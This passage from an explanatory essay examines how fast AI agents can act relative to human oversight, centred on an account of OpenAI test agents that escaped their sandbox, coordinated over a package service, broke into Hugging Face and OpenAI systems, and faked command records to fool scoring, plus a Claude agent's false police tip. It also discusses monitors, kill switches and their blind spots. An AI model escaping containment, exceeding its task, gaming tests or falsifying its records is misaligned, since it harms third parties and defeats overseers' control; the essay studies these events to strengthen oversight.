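| Stopping: Knight halts the orders | About 10:15 | Not recorded separately |

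A person takes about half a second to choose between two buttons, which is 1/5,400 of those 45 minutes, so reacting instantly would have saved Knight almost nothing. Reading the emails could have prevented the loss altogether, since the staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened.

Even after 9:30, Knight could have disconnected the system without knowing what was wrong with it. If the losses had built up evenly, disconnecting at 9:35 would have limited them to about $50 million. They probably didn't build up evenly, since the attempted fix made things worse. Disconnecting would have interrupted the legitimate orders Knight was handling for customers, so the decision wasn't easy to make quickly. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect the system.

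A better-run company would probably have responded sooner than Knight, whose controls were unusually poor. The case is also unrepresentative because firms that stop a faulty program within a minute don't become the subject of SEC orders. But Power Peg was a simple program that repeated the same action and wasn't designed to conceal its activity. An AI agent that changed its approach whenever someone blocked it could take much longer to understand.

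Reflexes take up most of the response time only when a person is already watching, recognises the danger at once and has an obvious way to stop it. Drivers sometimes meet all three conditions, but nobody at PocketOS met any of them during the nine seconds in which its database disappeared.

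## What has happened when AI agents acted before people noticed?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a campaign, rather than a single act like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. They got out of their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They had access to its live systems for more than two days, and OpenAI didn't realise its own agents were responsible until a week after they lost that access. Both companies published timelines, and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' reasoning, so it is possible to work out where the time went. Times below are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

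### A test that some agents couldn't pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service that many of them shared.

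Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent. They rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to start probing the sandbox.

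The speed argument begins with an agent that meets an obstacle. Here, the agent had a harmless goal, which was to get a passing score on a test, and the obstacle was that the task had no proper solution.

### Six weeks of warnings

The first signs appeared in May, while OpenAI was training its models. On May 12 an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unplanned message board. On May 26 agents used the same service to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of disallowed internet access. The intrusion at Hugging Face happened more than six weeks later.

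On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI had detected the problem and understood much of it within about a day, but its decision about how to respond looks poor in hindsight. Hacking tests are expected to produce suspicious activity, so the alert may have looked like a false alarm. More than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered that agents were communicating.

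The agents controlled the service until July 4, when they used it so heavily that it crashed. While trying to restore it on July 5, staff found the unauthorised changes, opened a security incident and took the service offline. They had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on July 6, about five and a half hours after opening the incident. The rebuilt version blocked the routes the agents had used to gain control, and OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to the software's developer.

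Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on July 8, having found another way through the rebuilt service. That was about 47 hours after the rebuild, but OpenAI had paused its hacking tests for part of that time. The earliest agents in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) started at about 21:00 on July 7. If no other agents had been working on the problem earlier that day, these agents took about three hours to get through the rebuilt service.

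The rebuild wiped the old messages but couldn't remove what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model while the message board and the internet route were in use. OpenAI later searched the training records and found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for getting around its environment's limits, and had done so more often as training went on.

### The intrusion

| Time (UTC) | Event |
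|---|---|
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
| July 8, about 23:00 | An agent starts what becomes the main message board |
| July 10, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
| July 11, 04:38 | An agent obtains secrets from Hugging Face's live systems |
| July 11, 16:07 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
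| July 12, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| July 13, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI gets its next alert |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |

The agents spent the first two days looking for a way into Hugging Face's systems. When one found a way to read private files and posted it on the message board, others stopped what they were doing and used it. METR found that the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Roughly 700 agents took part in all.

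The agents needed another eleven and a half hours to get from reading files to running commands. They then went from a single machine to administrator access on several clusters, or groups of machines, in under 13 hours. A configuration mistake helped them considerably. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, describes a shared account that had administrator rights it should never have had.

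It isn't clear that human attackers would have been slower at this stage. The agents had commands running on several of Hugging Face's machines within two hours of the first command. The criminal groups that CrowdStrike tracked in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine, though that isn't quite the same measure.

The agents that stopped at about 01:30 on July 12 included the most important coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was. It is very unlikely to have been a response to the intrusion, which OpenAI didn't yet know about. The remaining agents still copied some of Hugging Face's private source code early on July 13. The group that Hugging Face shut out was much smaller than the one that had broken in, and nobody knows how far the full group would have got.

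The damage was modest. Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests, and it found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It can't undo the copying of its code, but the copies seem to have stayed with OpenAI's agents and the outside services they used.

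### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17, the day after the announcement, to ask whether the intrusion had affected any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, on a Sunday, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving the package service. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials because the intruder had stolen them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned who the intruder was.

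By the time of the July 19 alert, which was unrelated to Hugging Face, agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. This is the only part of the incident in which a quicker response to an alert would clearly have helped. The alert came at 12:03. By 14:43 agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's storage. By 15:59 they had full control of the machine that ran the package service, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. At 17:34 an agent solved the hacking challenge it had been set, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37.

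Some of the agents that day ran on a different research model. They found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access without finding a new flaw. Whoever cleans up after an agent has to find everything it left behind, or the next agent may be able to skip the slow work of finding a flaw.

Stopping the agents also took more than a week. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by July 20. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down everything that used the family of research models, but on July 29 it found another version still running and shut that down too. There were tens of thousands of agents on several models, and the staff had to work out which ones to stop.

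OpenAI's three alerts about this activity, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, all fell on a weekend, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. That may be chance, but fewer people are usually at work on weekends, while agents keep the same pace all week.

### Three actions a minute

The replay page for Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* puts the number of actions that investigators recovered at 17,613. The first was at 02:28 on July 9 and the last at 14:14 on July 13, so they cover just under 108 hours:

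17,613 actions ÷ 107.8 hours ≈ 163 an hour, or 2.7 a minute

The agents as a group averaged 2.7 actions a minute. If a person needs 20 seconds to read and judge one action, 2.7 actions take 54 seconds, so one attentive reader could just about have kept up with the average pace. On July 11, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions, or 5.3 a minute. By comparison, Knight Capital's faulty server made about 1,500 trades a second.

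In practice, nobody could have read along as the agents acted, because they disguised much of their traffic and sent it through ordinary public websites. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints a summary in which Hugging Face explains that investigators pieced the actions together afterwards, mainly from logs on an outside computer that the agents had used as a base. Anything the agents did elsewhere is missing, so the real pace was higher. The recovered actions average only 25 for each of the 700 agents over four and a half days, which can't be all they did. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

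Most of the 17,613 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), which quotes Hugging Face on "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced". That speed is probably the best evidence from this case that AI systems can act faster than humans can respond. After OpenAI rebuilt the package service, agents found another way to the internet within two days. On July 13, a week after the rebuild, they took administrator control of the service again through another previously unknown flaw. After each repair, the agents kept trying other routes until one worked.

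How much did that speed contribute to the outcome? Take the first theft of Hugging Face's secrets, at 04:38 on July 11, as the point of no return. For agents that started at 21:00 on July 7, the action time was then about 80 hours. OpenAI's next alert came 279 hours after they started, and its staff began stopping the runs about 5.6 hours after that:

80 hours < 279 hours unnoticed + 5.6 hours to respond

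The speed of OpenAI's response and of the agents' work mattered little compared with the eleven and a half days in which OpenAI had no alert. Even an instant response to the alert, when it came, would have been more than eight days too late. The agents could also have worked at a third of their speed, taking 240 hours, and still have finished before OpenAI stopped them, though Hugging Face might have caught slower agents first.

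The calculation favors OpenAI because it ignores the earlier warnings. If staff had stopped the tests on June 27 and not resumed them until they understood why agents were communicating and how the agents had got out, staff would have had two weeks to spare.

The agents also went unnoticed for a time at Hugging Face, where they got the company's secrets early on a Saturday morning and lost their access on Monday, about 57 hours later. noze reports that several of the company's security systems detected signs of the attack while it was under way, but nothing ranked those signs highly enough or combined them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, "any day of the week".

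### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents behaved. Three researchers spent six days at the company. They examined the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

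Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times on the board. Some agents assigned work to others, and the group developed rules for who could change shared files and when to wait. Agents also ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. One experiment was to finish the test early and leave behind a small program that would report on how the scoring worked. METR believes the group reached some results this way that no single agent could have, however long it ran.

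Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring system would check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't earned. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive the check, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

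The investigators and the companies differ slightly on the agents' motive. Hugging Face described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gave largely the same explanation in its report. METR thinks the agents mainly hoped to learn how the scoring worked, since many of them already considered their tasks impossible. METR's account is probably closer to the truth, because it draws on a large set of transcripts that Hugging Face didn't have. In either case, the agents seriously damaged a third party's security over a test score, and they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

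Some agents also developed a way to fool the automatic scoring by faking the record of their commands, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, always as a small and obvious test. The investigators found few attempts to deceive people, the worst being along the lines of an agent that proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description. But the same technique would work on a person who relied on the transcript, so a future group of agents with a reason to avoid its supervisors could use it to go unnoticed for longer.

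These findings warrant caution. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report, although METR states that it removed nothing important without saying so. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. The investigators also agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how its staff responded, so the account of events on June 27 and July 19 comes from OpenAI alone, though much of it is unflattering to the company.

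### Whether better monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI has since extended a monitoring system in which AI models read agents' reasoning and actions and alert staff to anything worrying. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

If the page had come exactly 24 hours before the first theft, and staff had taken the same 5.6 hours as on July 19 to begin stopping the runs, they would have begun about 18 hours before the theft. The earlier warning would have given them this time without anyone having to react faster.

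The estimate is plausible, because the agents made no secret of their plans in their written reasoning. METR found that even agents who wanted to falsify the record of their actions showed no interest in hiding their thoughts. That makes this an easy case for a monitor that reads reasoning, and a group that did hide its reasoning would be harder to catch. OpenAI also made the estimate after the fact, when it knew what to look for, and it hasn't said how many false alarms the system would have raised over the same weeks. And a page only helps if somebody acts on it. The alert on June 27 reached people who looked into it, found agents misusing the package service and let the run continue. (OpenAI has changed its rules for such decisions too.)

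### AI on the defending side

Hugging Face used AI both to detect the attack and to understand it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models sort through the company's security records to separate real signs of trouble from routine noise, and that connecting several such signs revealed the intrusion. Staff then had AI agents analyse the log of more than 17,000 actions. The agents worked out the order of events, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

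That saves real time in understanding what happened, the stage of the response that took up nearly all of Knight Capital's 45 minutes. The benefit here was limited, though, because the agents had been inside since Saturday morning, and much of the log came from the outside computer they had used as a base, which Hugging Face reached only while driving them out. The analysis helped the company clean up thoroughly and know what to tell its customers, but it couldn't shorten the time the agents had already spent inside over the weekend.

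Hugging Face first tried to do the analysis with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether an attacker or an investigator sends it. The attackers didn't have this obstacle. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model in advance so that they don't lose time during an emergency.

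The company also drew a more general lesson, quoted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A skilled human intruder could have used the same flaws. But a mistake is now less likely to go unnoticed for years, as the shared account's excessive rights apparently did, because hundreds of agents can search for it over a weekend.

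### A false tip to the police

Most unnoticed actions by agents are much smaller than this. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and in the company's own work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which is also how the trouble at OpenAI began.

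In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. But the company took two months to notice, which is a long time given that it was running the agent itself and had every reason to check what it did. Nothing had crashed and no bill had arrived, so there was no obvious sign to alert anyone. If officers had taken the misleading tip seriously, it could have done harm long before anyone at Anthropic looked. The company responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal tests, which removes the agents' opportunity to act this way and doesn't depend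 on people noticing sooner.

### The attack that didn't come

Fears about AI speed can also be exaggerated, at least at first. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

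Word of the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, leaked before the fixes were ready. Site owners worldwide then had to install an update, and many people feared that attackers with AI would break in first. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others limited access to their sites for a time, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

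Unlike OpenAI in July, the defenders knew about the danger before most of the harm could happen. They had time for slow, ordinary measures, such as installing an update or taking a site offline for a while, and these may have been enough. AI also helped the defenders, because the people who used it to find the flaws reported them.

However, five days is too short to be sure that the attackers lost. In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, victims typically took 14 days to learn that someone was inside. An attacker who broke into a website on October 22 and kept quiet could easily have still been unnoticed on October 26. The decoy servers show that the flaws were usable in practice, and the lack of reports rules out only attacks that people would have noticed immediately.

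## Can oversight be made as fast as the systems it watches?

When a danger develops faster than people can respond, engineers usually have people choose the response in advance, when there is time to think. A machine then carries it out if a reading passes a certain point. A household fuse works this way, and so did the five-second trading pause that interrupted the Flash Crash.

### Stops in markets, reactors and aircraft

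Stock exchanges have automatic stops called circuit breakers. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes. Trading stops again if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day if it reaches 20%. The two shorter halts don't apply late in the afternoon. Each stock also has its own price band, and trading in it pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

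Pre-trade limits act before an order reaches the exchange, unlike circuit breakers, which act after prices have moved. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to check orders automatically and reject any that exceed a preset limit. Knight Capital broke this rule because no control blocked the orders that took its account past its limit.

A badly chosen trigger for an automatic halt can make things worse. In January 2016 China began halting share trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. Because the two thresholds were so close, investors had good reason to sell before the market shut. On the fourth trading day, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system that night.

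Nuclear engineers go further and plan for operators who do nothing. In German and British practice, a plant must be designed to stay safe for roughly the first 30 minutes of an accident without operator action, though operators may still act. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the fuel. When enough sensors detect a dangerous temperature or pressure, the protection system cuts the current and the rods drop in within seconds. A power failure also releases the rods, so it shuts the reactor down too.

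The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows why designers are wary of early intervention. Emergency cooling started automatically about two minutes in, but the operators misread the reactor's state and cut the cooling back, and part of the core melted.

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with a system to prevent them from crashing into the ground. It compares the plane's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes over, rolls the plane upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a trainee in Arizona who had passed out during a tight turn. It doesn't act until almost the last moment, because pilots would probably switch it off if it kept interrupting them.

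All of these stops depend on a known danger, a measurable trigger and a safe state to fall back to:

| | Known danger | Measurable trigger | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Panic or faulty software | A 7% fall in the index | No trading for 15 minutes |
| Pre-trade limit | A mistaken or excessive order | Order above the limit | Order rejected |
| Reactor shutdown | Overheating fuel | Temperature, pressure and similar readings | Rods in, cooling on |
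| F-16 recovery | Flying into the ground | Predicted path meets the terrain | Wings level, climbing |

A reactor's safe state requires both inserting the control rods and cooling the fuel, because the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. When an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel melted after a tsunami knocked out the cooling.

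### Whether AI agents meet the same conditions

People know broadly which outcomes they want AI agents to avoid, such as break-ins and mass deletions, but not how an agent might cause them. Reactor designers can draw on decades of experience with a few types of plant, whereas AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers document their safeguards before continuing any major training run. Ideally they would produce a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence about the risks. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

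The trigger can often work even when an agent's algorithm is new. The agent can usually affect the outside world only through something like a network connection, a credential or a payment, and software can monitor those without understanding the algorithm. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

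That trigger is clear because no legitimate job in that environment uses the internet. A trigger is much harder to find when an agent's normal work looks like the harmful act. Claude submitted its false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, through a web form that anyone could fill in. OpenAI has also found that checking actions one at a time no longer reveals the aim of a model that works for hours, days or weeks. In one case where earlier models had given up, a model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could post code on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

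The safe state depends on the agent's job. Pausing an agent that is taking a test wastes little more than some computing time. Pausing one halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system could leave the records split between the two systems, which may be worse than letting it finish. Programmers can often create a safe state, though. Many databases can treat a group of changes as a single unit and undo all of them if something interrupts the work.

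Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. A program it launched may keep running, and a password it posted online stays there.

### OpenAI's response times

Since the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI has published targets for how quickly it responds to trouble in its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August, describes the first part of the process:

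1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes.
2. If one finds something suspicious, it passes the case to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its reasoning where available, and the whole course of its work.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring brings worrying activity to light.
4. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

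In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping jobs that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that each time a job requests more output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if Control Room has marked it as stopped. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests.

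Each of the three times applies to a different part of the response:

| Target | What it shortens | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alert within 30 minutes | The end of the unnoticed interval | The time before monitoring finds anything |
| Pause if staff can't clear the alert within 30 minutes | Understanding and deciding | Alerts that staff wrongly dismiss |
| Output stops within 35 seconds | Stopping | Everything before the order to stop |

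If every step takes the maximum time allowed, OpenAI stops the agent just over an hour after monitoring finds the problem. The 35-second halt is about 1% of that time, so making it instant would hardly change the total. The new pause rule probably matters most. On July 19, staff took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the runs. Under the rule, they would have paused the agents by about 12:33, almost three and a half hours before the agents had full control of the machine running the package service. But neither measure would have shortened the eleven days before that alert.

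An hour is still a long time for an agent. The model that found a flaw in its sandbox took about an hour, so it could have finished before a pause even if monitoring had picked up its first attempt. The response could be much faster if software gave the order to stop. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's monitoring system can now pause a job directly, depending on the risk. This removes the half hour for human review, which makes the 35 seconds matter more. In 35 seconds, a model as fast as Claude Fable 5.1 can write about 2,200 tokens, enough for a 200-line program, and the agent at PocketOS took nine seconds to delete the database.

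Automatic stops can also fail. When a research model got out of a restricted training environment on September 20, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, faster than OpenAI's 30-minute target, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

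### Slowing the agent down

People can also get more time by making the agent slower, which requires no improvement in their own response. If an operator adds a delay before an irreversible action, the agent reaches the point of no return first only if

action time + delay < unnoticed interval + response time

At PocketOS, where Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, an hour's delay would probably have been enough. A delay helps much less if nobody knows it has begun. In July, OpenAI began stopping its agents about 205 hours after they first stole secrets from Hugging Face's live systems, so a silent delay would have had to last more than eight days to be useful. A delay that also sends an alert needs to be only a little longer than the response time, or about six hours at the pace of OpenAI's staff that month.

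Rate limits reduce the damage that builds up before anyone responds. Suppose a faulty agent deletes 100 customer records a second, and people take ten minutes to notice and stop it. The agent will delete 60,000 records in that time, but only 100 if the system limits it to ten deletions a minute. A rate limit is useless when a single command deletes everything, so it works best with a delay on the largest actions.

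Narrow credentials and a lack of internet access can prevent the action altogether. Since the intrusion, OpenAI has required stronger sandboxes for code that its models write and has reduced "standing privileges", which are permissions that stay in force even when nobody needs them. It has also designed its network controls so that breaking into one service isn't enough to get an agent onto the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, makes sandboxing the main safeguard during research and makes close monitoring more important once staff start using a model.

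Recent attacks by people using AI suggest that such ordinary measures still work. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They had become faster and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, as the title of the NCSC's own post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, reflects. The agency judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

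This is good evidence that a fast attacker doesn't always win. A hundred thousand attempts on a flaw the owner has already fixed will all fail. But the finding covers only attacks that somebody noticed, mostly by criminals with cheap tools, and the strongest models can find flaws that nobody has had a chance to fix. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published within days, warns that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

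Many organisations also don't follow good security practice. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists weak access controls and underfunded maintenance and recovery among problems that have persisted for decades. An organisation that takes months to install an update is at greater risk when attackers can try every known flaw in a weekend.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore its output and bring it to a safe stop with a button or similar control. They must also be aware that people tend to rely on machines too much. The article sets no time limit for any of this, but it requires oversight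 to suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then they won't cover a case like the July intrusion, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. Many coding agents will also fall outside the high-risk category. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model already on the market, but it can't make that decision in minutes.

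The US military has had to address the problem of speed more directly. Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The usual example is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. These systems may select and fire at objects such as missiles, but not at people, and an operator must be able to stop them before they do unacceptable damage.

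People may give up the decision about each shot if the task is narrow and they decide in advance where and when the weapon may fire. This exemption fits a missile defence gun because its operators know what an incoming missile looks like. A similar exemption would be hard to write for an AI agent with a general instruction to defend a computer network, since the agent might need to shut down almost anything.

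The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). Lieu, now chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

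The bill could make it much faster to stop an AI system at a company that has no working switch. But a government order would probably be slow, because officials would first have to hear about the problem, understand it and decide that it met the definition. That might be fast enough for a campaign lasting weeks, but not for one lasting hours. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off or when that would be justified. If a company used the same model for customer service in hospitals and for the job that went wrong, shutting it down would stop both.

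### False alarms, blind spots and lost work

The most obvious objection to automatic stops is that they go off when nothing is wrong, which can be deadly if the response is itself dangerous. Boeing's 737 MAX had a system that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was pitched up too steeply. The system relied on one sensor at a time, and after faulty readings it forced down two airliners, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

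Pausing a research agent is much safer than pushing an airliner's nose down, so developers can accept many more false alarms. Suppose a needless pause costs $1,000 and failing to stop a real break-in costs $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real break-in is above about 1 in 10,000, so the policy could save money even if nearly all pauses were false alarms. But staff may tire of the interruptions and weaken the trigger, the outcome the F-16's designers were trying to avoid.

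The trade-off is less favourable outside a laboratory. A false alarm at a bank could cut off thousands of customers, and an attacker could trigger one deliberately. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, but a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong machine causes the kind of disruption an attacker wants.

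Another objection is that AI monitors may share the weaknesses of the models they watch. If three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same action only once in 1,000 times. But if similar training makes 5% of dangerous actions look harmless to every monitor, adding more monitors trained that way can't bring the share missed below 5%.

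The best remedy is to use different kinds of evidence. Reactors can use temperature, pressure and neutron readings because one fault is unlikely to distort all three. OpenAI's detectors use a model's internal activity, while its investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning, so they may fail in different ways. A simple rule, such as stopping any job that connects to the internet, requires no AI judgment. Simple rules also miss some problems, but probably not the same ones that AI monitors miss.

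Oversight also takes resources away from useful work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches, though The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company hasn't revealed what share of its computing it monitors. The security changes after July caused "great cost and delays" to its research, including a two-week pause in some training. A competitor that skips these measures can move faster, at least until it has an incident of its own.

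Developers can limit delays by applying the slowest safeguards only where they matter most. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its agents' actions were irreversible, so delaying only those would leave the rest at full speed. This would still be a burden for some users, because most of what an email-sending agent does is irreversible. The software would also have to recognise an irreversible action beforehand, which the agent at PocketOS failed to do.

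### Whether automatic oversight is still human oversight

If software detects the problem and stops the agent, people may not learn about it until afterwards. Some critics would say this replaces human oversight with more automation, but having a person make the decision doesn't guarantee much human judgment. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The crew were formally in control, but they had about a minute to decide and little time to question the system's identification of the jet. They fired, killing both airmen.

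People can exercise more judgment when they decide in advance what should trigger a pause than when they have a minute to respond to an alarm. They can test the trigger, argue about it and ask outsiders to check it. This is reasonable human oversight as long as they can still change the trigger, see every time it went off and decide whether to restart the system. Restarting should be the slow step, because a system that stays paused while people investigate usually does no further harm.

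This defence is stronger for a fixed trigger than for an AI monitor. People who set a rule to stop any job that reaches the internet have made the decision themselves. If they instead ask an AI model to stop anything that looks dangerous, they have only decided to trust its judgment, and may not know what it will count as dangerous until it acts. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If that happens, people will need to check the monitors as carefully as the agents, and do much of that checking before an emergency, because they won't have time during one.

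## When would a head start become a catastrophe?

An AI that acts before people can respond may do little harm if they can put things right afterwards. Its head start becomes a catastrophe if they can't undo serious harm, or if the AI's lead keeps growing until they can no longer catch up.

### From deleted files to deaths

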